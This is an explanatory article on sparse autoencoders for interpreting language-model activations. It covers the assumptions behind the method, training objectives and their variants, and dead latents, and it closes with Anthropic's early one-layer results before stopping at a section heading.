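# Sparse autoencoders for finding interpretable features in neural network activations: the training objective and its three unproven conditions

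## What a sparse autoencoder is meant to recover

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It learns to reconstruct each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. It drew wide attention when Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to a small language model at the AI company Anthropic. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, sparse autoencoders and their close relatives had become the most popular way to break activations into components without labelled data.

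Users of a sparse autoencoder hope that its dictionary entries are the variables the language model computes with. For that to be true, each activation vector has to be a sum of a few features, the model has to have more features than dimensions, and the directions the autoencoder finds have to mean something a person can state. Successful training does not show that any of these conditions holds.

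### One sentence passing through a layer

To process the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table," a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, $d$ is 2,304.

Now follow the token "cabinet" into one of Gemma's 26 layers. The attention part of the layer brings in information from earlier positions. It might, for instance, carry over the fact that the subject of the sentence was the plural "keys", which helps the model predict "are" and not "is". The feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on this one position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function (in the simplest design ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers.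 Both parts add their output to the vector that came in:

$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

The running vector $h$ is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The neuron outputs are the numbers in the middle of the MLP, just after the nonlinear function. An activation here is the vector of either kind that the network produces at one layer for one input position, and researchers train autoencoders on both. Bricken and colleagues used the 512 neurons of a one-layer model, while Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

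### From neurons to directions

The obvious way to interpret such a network is to take one neuron at a time, see which inputs make it fire, and infer its meaning from them. This works for some neurons, such as those in image classifiers that fire for curves at a particular angle and for very little else. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite this neuron contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting a shared visual property that people overlook. In the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests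 and Korean text.

Neurons with several meanings make it much harder to explain what a network computes. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be considered individually.

Olah and colleagues also found a hint about the cause in InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its input region and car windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can still distinguish them. No single neuron in the mixed layer stands for "car", although a particular pattern across many neurons may.

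A pattern across neurons is a direction in activation space, and the dot product of an activation with that direction measures how strongly the activation contains the pattern. A well-known result on word vectors had already given some reason to think directions carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". In the residual stream there is hardly an alternative to looking for directions, because the individual coordinates have no special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get a model that behaves identically but whose coordinates are all different. Individual neurons do have a special status, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but the cat-and-car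 neuron shows that they don't necessarily line up with anything meaningful.

### The assumed model of an activation

If meaningful directions exist, the simplest guess is that an activation is a sum of them:

$$x = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_M f_M + \text{error}$$

- $x$ is the activation, a vector of $d$ numbers.
- $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector of length one in the same $d$-dimensional space. It stays the same for every input.
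- $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in this particular activation. It is zero when the feature is absent and positive when it is present.
- $M$ is the number of features the model has. Nobody knows it for any real language model.
- The error is whatever the sum leaves out.

For the token "cabinet", one nonzero coefficient might represent furniture and another an earlier plural subject whose verb has not yet appeared. Nearly all the other coefficients would be zero, including those for Korean text and HTTP requests.

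The autoencoder produces a sum of the same shape:

$$\hat{x} = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + \dots + z_N w_N + b$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $b$ is a constant vector. Each of the $N$ learned units is called a latent. Its encoder vector detects something in $x$ and yields the number $z_j$, and its decoder vector $w_j$ writes what was detected back into the reconstruction. The full set of decoder vectors is the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues connect the two equations with the premise that training for accurate and sparse reconstruction will make the $w_j$ line up with the $f_j$.

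A feature, here, is a variable that the model represents, and a latent is a part of the autoencoder. Many papers call both "features", which obscures the assumption that latents match features. Whether a given latent does is an empirical question, and it is harder to settle because the field has no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude chemical structure that a protein-folding network might use but no chemist has thought of. They settled, loosely, on the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of features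 or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The equation's use of addition assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, when several concepts are present together, the activation is the sum of their vectors, and when a concept is present more strongly, its vector is longer. The hypothesis concerns only the step from features to activations. The model can still use highly nonlinear computation to detect from the text that a plural subject's verb has yet to appear, and it almost certainly does.

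Elhage and colleagues give reasons to expect features to be represented linearly. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step, whereas a nonlinear code would take several layers to decode. There are a number of counterexamples, and how much they matter depends on how strong a version of the claim one defends. The mildest version, that some concepts are directions, is well supported, for example by experiments in which researchers add a vector to the activations and the model's output shifts as expected. The strongest, that all concepts are directions, is false for at least some models, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, regard linearity as a useful approximation that holds in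 some settings. A sparse autoencoder's output, however, is always a weighted sum of fixed vectors plus a constant, so where a model stores something in another form, the autoencoder either approximates it with several directions or leaves it in the error.

### Origins in the study of vision

Olshausen and Field (1996) applied the same equation to images in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They wrote a photograph as a sum of basis functions, each multiplied by a coefficient, and conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", meaning that a few descriptors from a large set are enough to represent any one image. They minimised an objective with two terms, one penalising reconstruction error and the other penalising activity spread over many coefficients. They trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten scenes of the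 American northwest, and most became small, localised stripes at various angles and scales. Cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to similar patterns.

Two checks made this result persuasive. The method recovered the right components from artificial images that Olshausen and Field had built from known parts, and its results could be compared with physiologists' independent measurements of cells in the visual cortex. No such measurements exist for a dictionary learned from a language model.

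The older procedure also had to solve for the coefficients of each image step by step. A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with an encoder that computes them in one pass, which makes it practical to process billions of activations. Bricken and colleagues also preferred this weaker method because a very powerful search might find features in the activations that the model itself could never extract, whereas an encoder closely resembles the model's own MLP layers.

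### Sparsity

The first condition is that few features are present at once, so all but a small number of the coefficients $a_i$ are zero for a typical activation. The activation itself is usually dense, meaning nearly all of its $d$ numbers are nonzero.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) applies the sparsity condition to each feature separately, requiring it to be zero with a probability of at least $S$. The average number of features present at once is then at most $M(1-S)$, where $M$ is the total number of features, so the more features there are, the rarer each must be to keep that average small. With 100,000 features, each absent at least 99% of the time, an average of up to 1,000 could be present on each token, which is a lot for a space of 2,304 dimensions.

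Training makes the latents sparse whether or not the network's own features are. Some autoencoders are trained with a penalty on latent activity, and others keep only the $k$ largest latents and set the rest to zero. An autoencoder of the second kind would return no more than $k$ active latents even for random noise. Korznikov and colleagues report between 80 and 320 active latents per activation in Gemma-2-2B, but they chose those values as training targets, so the counts are not evidence of how many features Gemma was using. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes the general problem that the results reflect both the network and "the assumptions baked into our tools".

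The model's own variables must be off on most tokens. This is plausible for many of them. Arabic script accounts for only 0.13% of the tokens in the text that Bricken and colleagues used, so a variable for Arabic would be off most of the time. It is less plausible for a variable like a token's position in the text, which has a value at every token.

### Overcompleteness

The second condition is that $M$ exceeds $d$. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) call a code overcomplete when it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is the corresponding claim about neural networks, that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. This would explain polysemantic neurons, because if there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to take part in several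 features.

A small example shows the error that overlap causes. Let $d = 2$, and let there be three features, with directions $f_1 = (1, 0)$, $f_2 = (0, 1)$ and $f_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose that only the third is present, with strength 5, so that the activation is $(3, 4)$. The dot product with $f_1$ is 3, although feature 1 is absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It can be much weaker in higher dimensions, because the number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the dimension. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a great many features can overlap only slightly, and if few are present at once, the small errors seldom add up to a large one.

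The same example shows why overcompleteness needs sparsity. The activation $(3, 4)$ equals $5f_3$, but it also equals $3f_1 + 4f_2$ and infinitely many mixtures in between. With more directions than dimensions, the activation alone does not determine the coefficients. Favoring few nonzero coefficients selects $5f_3$. If the model had combined features 1 and 2, that answer would be wrong even though it reconstructs the activation perfectly.

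The researcher decides whether an autoencoder is overcomplete by setting its width, the number of latents, before training. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons, and these widths cannot all equal the number of features in the layer. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and neurons can become polysemantic for other reasons.

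### Interpretability

The third condition is that each recovered direction has one meaning that a person can state, and that the model uses the direction in a way that matches that meaning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a unit for the colour blue. It should be strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and turning it up or down should move the model's output towards or away from things to do with blue. Bricken and colleagues ask for both of these properties, and also that the latents together account for a significant part of what the layer does.

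The loss measures only reconstruction error and sparsity, so training does not directly encourage interpretable latents. People hope that sparse codes will be interpretable, but sparsity and interpretability are only loosely related. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could dedicate one latent to each activation in its training data, which would make the code as sparse as possible but explain nothing.

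The loss also doesn't depend on anything the model does after the layer in question. An activation contains information about the text that produced it, so a latent that fires on Arabic may reflect only that some of the text is Arabic, whether or not the model uses that direction. Bricken and colleagues raise this concern themselves. Because training doesn't use a latent's downstream effects, researchers can use them as an independent test by changing the latent's value and observing how the model's predictions change.

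A direction may also fail the first half of the condition and still be a real feature, because a network may compute with variables that people have no words for.

Even if all three conditions held, the autoencoder might not recover every feature. If two features always occur together and in the same proportion, the activations only ever contain their sum, which is a single direction that one latent reconstructs perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate such a pair, and that a sparse autoencoder should therefore not be taken to reveal the one true set of features.

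## The training objective and what it rewards

To train a sparse autoencoder, a researcher first runs a language model over a large amount of text and records its activations at one layer. The language model doesn't change during this process. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used 8 billion tokens for each autoencoder trained on activations from Gemma 2 9B. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used 40 billion for an autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4.

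### One training step

Each step takes a batch of activations, often a few thousand. In the design that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes one number per latent:

$$z_j = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j \cdot (x - b) + c_j\big)$$

Here $e_j$ is the latent's encoder vector, $c_j$ is a bias that makes the latent easier or harder to activate, and $b$ is the constant vector that the decoder adds back later. Because of the ReLU, a latent is either off or positive. The decoder then forms the reconstruction $\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j w_j + b$, and the loss compares it with the original:

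$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent values (the L1 norm). The researcher chooses the penalty's coefficient, $\lambda$, and a larger value gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. An optimiser computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change to each weight, and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss.

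Take a plane with three unit directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Suppose the autoencoder has already found the three feature directions, its encoder vectors equal its decoder vectors, and all biases are zero. For the activation $(1, 0)$, the encoder computes $1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$ before the ReLU. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the code $(1, 0, 0)$. The reconstruction is exact, so the loss is only the sparsity penalty, $\lambda$.

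### Why the penalty is a sum and not a count

Researchers want few active latents, but penalising their number, the L0 norm, gives the optimiser no useful gradient. If a latent's value falls from 0.30 to 0.29, the number of active latents doesn't change, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The sum of the latents' values does fall, and penalising it pushes every active latent towards zero at the same rate.

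However, the optimiser can lower this sum without making the code any sparser. Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder vector halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged. The optimiser could repeat this indefinitely. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each decoder vector at one. A later penalty from Anthropic, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe in *Jumping Ahead*, multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder vector, so rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

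### Which code has the lowest loss

The three directions in the example sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The codes $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ both reconstruct the point $(1, 0)$ exactly, so only the penalty distinguishes them in the objective. It is $\lambda$ for the first and $2.5\lambda$ for the second. Every exact code has the form $(1+t,\ t,\ t)$ and a penalty of $(1 + 3t)\lambda$. Since latents can't be negative, the penalty is smallest at $t = 0$. If the model produced this activation from feature 1 alone, minimizing the penalty gives the correct code.

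Now suppose that features 2 and 3 only ever occur together, with equal strength. Their sum is $(-1, 0)$, which has length 1. A single latent pointing that way rebuilds the activation with a penalty of 1, while the true pair has a penalty of 2. The autoencoder with the lowest loss therefore has one merged latent and neither of the true features. Penalizing the number of active latents would give the same result, because the merged solution uses one and the true pair uses two. The merged latent also has the lower penalty for any two features that point in different directions, because the sum of two different unit vectors is always shorter than 2.

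An autoencoder can learn a latent for a combination of features even if they don't always occur together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a model that represents colour and shape independently. If "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular unit directions, the sparsity penalty for a red triangle is 2 when each has its own latent. With a third latent for the combination, the penalty falls to $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. An autoencoder with spare latents can therefore lower its loss by using one for red triangles, although the model has no such feature. Wider dictionaries leave more room for this. The same pressure also causes feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over part of its direction.

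### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also distorts the values of latents that point in exactly the right direction. Suppose that one feature is present with strength 1, its latent has the correct decoder vector, and $\lambda = 0.2$. The loss as a function of the latent's value is

$$(1 - z)^2 + 0.2z$$

Setting the derivative $-2(1 - z) + 0.2$ to zero gives $z = 0.9$. The loss there is 0.19, slightly below the 0.20 for a perfect reconstruction. For a feature of strength $a$, the best value is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 0.1 or less is set to zero, which may be useful if it was noise, but every stronger feature is also reduced by 0.1.

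The L1 penalty makes the values of active latents too small for the best reconstruction. This effect is called shrinkage, and it also occurs in the lasso, a regression method with the same penalty. Gao and colleagues tested for it in trained autoencoders by freezing the decoder and the set of active latents, then searching for the values that would reconstruct each activation best. In autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, those values were higher on average than the ones the encoder had produced.

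To correct the shrinkage caused by L1 after training, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, froze a trained autoencoder's encoder and decoder directions and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to an autoencoder trained with a better objective, so the L1 penalty had apparently led to worse directions too.

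### Measuring the result

Comparing autoencoders takes at least two numbers, one for sparsity and one for fidelity. L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents that fire on each activation vector. Measuring L0 doesn't require a gradient, so it works for comparison even though it can't be used as a training signal.

Explained variance measures fidelity to the activations:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

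where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an autoencoder that always outputs the mean scores 0. Either number can be made to look good at the expense of the other, so researchers usually train autoencoders at several sparsity levels and compare the resulting curves.

Explained variance treats all errors of the same size alike, but some affect the model's output much more than others. For a third measurement, researchers therefore replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the language model's remaining layers, and record how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. They often report this as loss recovered, a scale on which 100% means the model predicts as well as it does with the original activation and 0% means it predicts only as well as it does with the activation replaced by zeros.

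That scale can make an autoencoder look much better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions. The 16-million-latent autoencoder of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2% on it, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute comparison, which gives a much better idea of how much the autoencoder leaves out.

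### Replacing the L1 penalty

An encoder has two jobs: to decide which latents are active and to estimate how strongly. Only the first needs a sparsity penalty. Gated autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, give each latent two readings, a gate $g_j$ and a magnitude $m_j$, and set

$$z_j = \text{ReLU}(m_j) \text{ if } g_j > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \text{ReLU}(g_j) + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{gate}}\|^2$$

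The penalty now applies to the gates but not to the magnitudes. The third term is needed because an on/off switch has no useful gradient. It trains the gates to detect what is present by reconstructing the activation from the gate readings alone, through a frozen copy of the decoder. Gated autoencoders showed essentially no shrinkage, and at many sites they needed about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. Each training step takes up to 50% more compute, so the older design was given 50% more latents in the comparison. Human raters who didn't know which design a latent came from found the two about equally interpretable. Gated scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

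JumpReLU autoencoders penalise the count directly. Each latent has a learned threshold $\theta_j$. A reading above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below becomes zero:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active latents})$$

A latent's reading may be high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes above zero, when the feature is absent. A plain ReLU keeps these low positive readings. Lowering the latent's bias would remove them, but would also lower every correct reading by the same amount. A threshold sets them to zero without changing the correct readings.

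*Jumping Ahead* solves the problem of the missing gradient by averaging over many activations. Moving the threshold slightly almost never changes the loss on a single activation, but across many activations, some readings lie close enough to the threshold that the move switches them on or off, so the average loss changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that change from the readings within a narrow window around the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, their autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as well as the alternatives at equal sparsity. They had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders did, though no more than TopK ones. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

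TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest readings and sets the rest to zero. Dropping the penalty removes the cause of shrinkage, and choosing $k$ lets the researcher set L0 directly, whereas the L1 and JumpReLU designs require trying several values of $\lambda$. When Gao and colleagues repeated their search for better latent values on TopK autoencoders, the values no longer went up on average. But the dictionary becomes fitted to the chosen $k$. Letting a few more latents through after training improves the reconstruction, but letting many more through makes it substantially worse.

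Using a fixed $k$ also means assuming that every token contains the same number of features. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this assumption by keeping the $n \times k$ largest readings across a batch of $n$ activations. Some activations then use a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the codes with the fewest latents are for the marker that opens each text, whose activation carries little information. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so the code for one activation doesn't depend on which others are processed with it. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it also reconstructed them better than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest level.

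All four designs address or avoid shrinkage, but none removes the reason to merge features. If two features occur together, a TopK autoencoder can represent both with one merged latent, which takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two and leaves the other free for something else. With a JumpReLU penalty, the merged latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, while two separate latents add $2\lambda$.

### Nested dictionaries

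Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian dolls, change the reconstruction term. The researcher picks a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last being the full width, and adds up the errors of reconstructions that use only the first $m_i$ latents:

$$L = \sum_{i} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m_i}\|^2$$

The full objective also includes a term to discourage unused latents, and the activation function, usually BatchTopK, enforces sparsity. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can without the rest, which favours general latents such as one for "punctuation mark". Later latents can specialise in commas or question marks. If the general latent stopped firing on commas because a later latent covered them, the smallest reconstruction would get worse, since it doesn't include the comma latent.

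On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found less absorption and merging in nested autoencoders than in ordinary ones with the same L0, but slightly worse reconstruction. They are optimistic because a simple change to the loss reduced problems that many thought fundamental. But two features that always occur together would still end up in one latent, because the merged latent reconstructs them just as well at every dictionary size and leaves more latents for other features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in another training run or at another sparsity level.

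### Dead latents

A large share of a dictionary's latents can end up unused. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of latents were dead when no countermeasures were used. They also cite an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Dead latents waste computation and leave the dictionary with fewer usable directions than its nominal width.

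Ordinary training can't easily revive a dead latent. The latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and a small change to its encoder vector leaves its activation at zero, so its gradient is also zero. Barez and colleagues list several ways latents can die. The initial weights may point to regions with few activations, the penalty may be too strong early in training, or other latents may already have captured the dominant patterns.

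Bricken and colleagues periodically gave dead latents new weights based on activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues initialized each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector and added an auxiliary loss that trains a set of dead latents, typically 512, to reconstruct the autoencoder's remaining error. This loss gives at least some dead latents a gradient. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead.

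These remedies treat death as something that goes wrong during training. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in some models most latents are dead before training starts. With identical settings, they got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. The difference lies in the average activation $\mu$. At the start, when the biases are zero, a latent's reading splits into two parts:

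$$e_j \cdot x = e_j \cdot \mu + e_j \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Only the second part varies with the input. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of $-0.01$ on that coordinate receives about $-10$ from it on every input and never fires, while one with a weight of $+0.01$ receives about $+10$ and always fires.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of such outliers by $\gamma$, the length of $\mu$ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For 100,000 samples, they derive that a share of about $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$ of latents never gets a reading above zero, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is about one in 100,000 at $\gamma = 1$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3. In a TopK autoencoder, more latents are dead because the same few always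 have the largest readings. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of latents dead at the start was 0.82 for latents that never read above zero and 0.89 for those that never rank among the largest.

In principle the bias $b$ can learn to subtract $\mu$, but only slowly. On artificial data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it had moved only 50 to 70% of the way to $\mu$ after 2 million steps, and the auxiliary loss didn't speed it up. Setting $b$ to the centre of the activations before training solves most of the problem immediately. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. On the protein model ESM3, a centred dictionary with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with four times as many latents captured 73.

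Centring wasn't enough for Evo1, a model of DNA in which 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance. Only latents aligned with those few directions could activate, so Simon and colleagues had to equalise the variance across directions first. The finding matters less for language models, because Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead latents on every one they tested. Bricken and colleagues had already used the bias for centring in 2023, but later researchers did so inconsistently and didn't clearly explain when it was needed.

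### When the dictionary is right and the code is wrong

Even a perfect dictionary doesn't guarantee correct codes. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, suppose that feature 1 sometimes occurs alone, sometimes with feature 2 and sometimes with feature 3, and that every active feature has strength 1. The activations are then $(1, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$, and latent 1 should equal 1 on all three.

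With the encoder from the start of this section, latent 1 equals 1 when feature 1 is active alone but only 0.5 when one other feature is also active, because each of the other directions has a dot product of $-0.5$ with feature 1's direction. No other choice of weights makes the latent equal 1 both when feature 1 is alone and when it is paired with either of the others. Where a latent is active, its value is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. That function would have to equal 1 at $(1, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$. These points don't lie on a line, so the function would equal 1 everywhere, and the latent would also equal 1 when feature 1 is absent. A JumpReLU threshold doesn't help, since a constant value is either always above the threshold or always below it.

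A procedure that searched for the lowest-penalty exact code of each activation would get all three right. The amortisation gap is how far a one-step encoder falls short of such a search. The name comes from statistics, where "amortised" inference means learning one function for all inputs instead of solving each case separately. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return the best sparse code for every activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill et al., 2024) proved that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinear function must leave a gap, even when compressed sensing theory guarantees that the true sparse code is recoverable up to sign.

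Gao and colleagues observed this effect in trained TopK autoencoders. When they optimised the latent values, reconstruction improved noticeably, even though the values had no overall bias and the procedure couldn't change which latents were active. A latent's decoder vector may therefore match a feature even though the latent's activity doesn't reliably indicate when that feature is present.

A stronger encoder would narrow the gap, but it could also pick up variables that the model itself can't extract, which is why Bricken and colleagues preferred a weak one.

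### Low loss when the conditions are false

Nothing in the loss refers to the model's features, so an autoencoder can do very well on activations that violate all three conditions.

Suppose a model stores exactly two variables, along perpendicular axes of a two-dimensional space. Each takes random values between 0 and 1 and is present on every token, so the activations are not sparse sums, and there are no more features than dimensions. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 1$ could have nine latents spaced 10 degrees apart across the quarter-plane where the activations lie. Every activation is then within 5 degrees of a latent, so the squared error is at most $\sin^2 5°$, or 0.8%, of the activation's squared length. The autoencoder has an L0 of 1 and an explained variance of about 99%. By the usual measures it has found a sparse and overcomplete code, with more than four times as many latents as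 dimensions, but none of its latents corresponds to either variable. Adding latents lowers the error further, and Gao and colleagues note that with infinitely many it could reach zero.

A sparse autoencoder can do well on its training objective even if its latents are not interpretable. If we shuffled the texts behind a real language model's saved activations, so that each vector was paired with a random passage, training would still produce the same dictionary with the same loss, L0 and explained variance, because it uses only the vectors. But the passages on which a latent fires would have nothing in common.

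## The first results on language models, from one layer to GPT-4

In autumn 2023, two groups reported that sparse autoencoders trained on language model activations had produced latents people could interpret. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). The Pythia study built on an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had tried the method on a one-layer transformer. Anthropic had been exploring the method in parallel, as one of several approaches. By June 2024, Anthropic had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI had applied it to GPT-4, both then in commercial use.

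### A transformer with one layer

Bricken and colleagues trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text dataset. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions and its MLP has 512 neurons. In a one-layer model, little happens after the MLP except the step that turns the residual stream into logits, the scores for each possible next token. A latent's effect on the output is therefore almost linear and easy to calculate.

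They trained the autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the MLP and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons. Of these, 168 never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The analysis covers only the other 3,636.

Bricken and colleagues presented the work only as evidence that there are better units of analysis than individual neurons, and that a sparse autoencoder can find them in a small transformer.

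### One latent for Arabic script

The latent they examined in most detail fires on text in Arabic script. To check this, they needed a definition of Arabic script that didn't depend on the latent. They scored each string of tokens $s$ by

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

which is high when the string is much more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training text as a whole. Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so the score is easy to estimate.

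The first check was specificity, meaning whether the text is in Arabic script when the latent fires. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The share is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where its value is above 5. The strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the output, but Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the weak ones could mean that the latent's direction is slightly wrong.

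The second check was sensitivity, or whether the latent fires when the text is in Arabic script, and often it doesn't. In the paper's examples, it did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", five times, and another latent fired in exactly those places. When the tokenizer splits a character into two tokens, the latent fires only on the last one. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent and the Arabic-script score was 0.74. "Arabic script" is therefore a good description of when the latent fires, but several latents together represent the script.

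A flawed definition can also lower the correlation. A latent for DNA sequences had a correlation of 0.8 with a score for strings made only of the letters A, T, C and G. In nearly all the displayed cases where they disagreed, the text was DNA but contained a space or punctuation that the score didn't allow for.

The third check was the latent's effect on the model's output, which training had not used. Bricken and colleagues multiplied the latent's decoder vector by the model's later weights to see which tokens it makes more likely, and found a distinct group of Arabic characters and fragments of them. When they set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens and better at predicting some punctuation. Finally, they fixed latents at a high value while the model generated text, and the text matched the latents' interpretations. These results are evidence that the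 latent plays a part in the model's computation and doesn't only reflect the training text.

They also checked that the latent didn't just match a single neuron. The neuron whose activity correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Another autoencoder, applied to a second transformer trained from a different random start, produced a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. Across the dictionary, latents had a median correlation of 0.72 with their best match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

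### Scoring a whole dictionary

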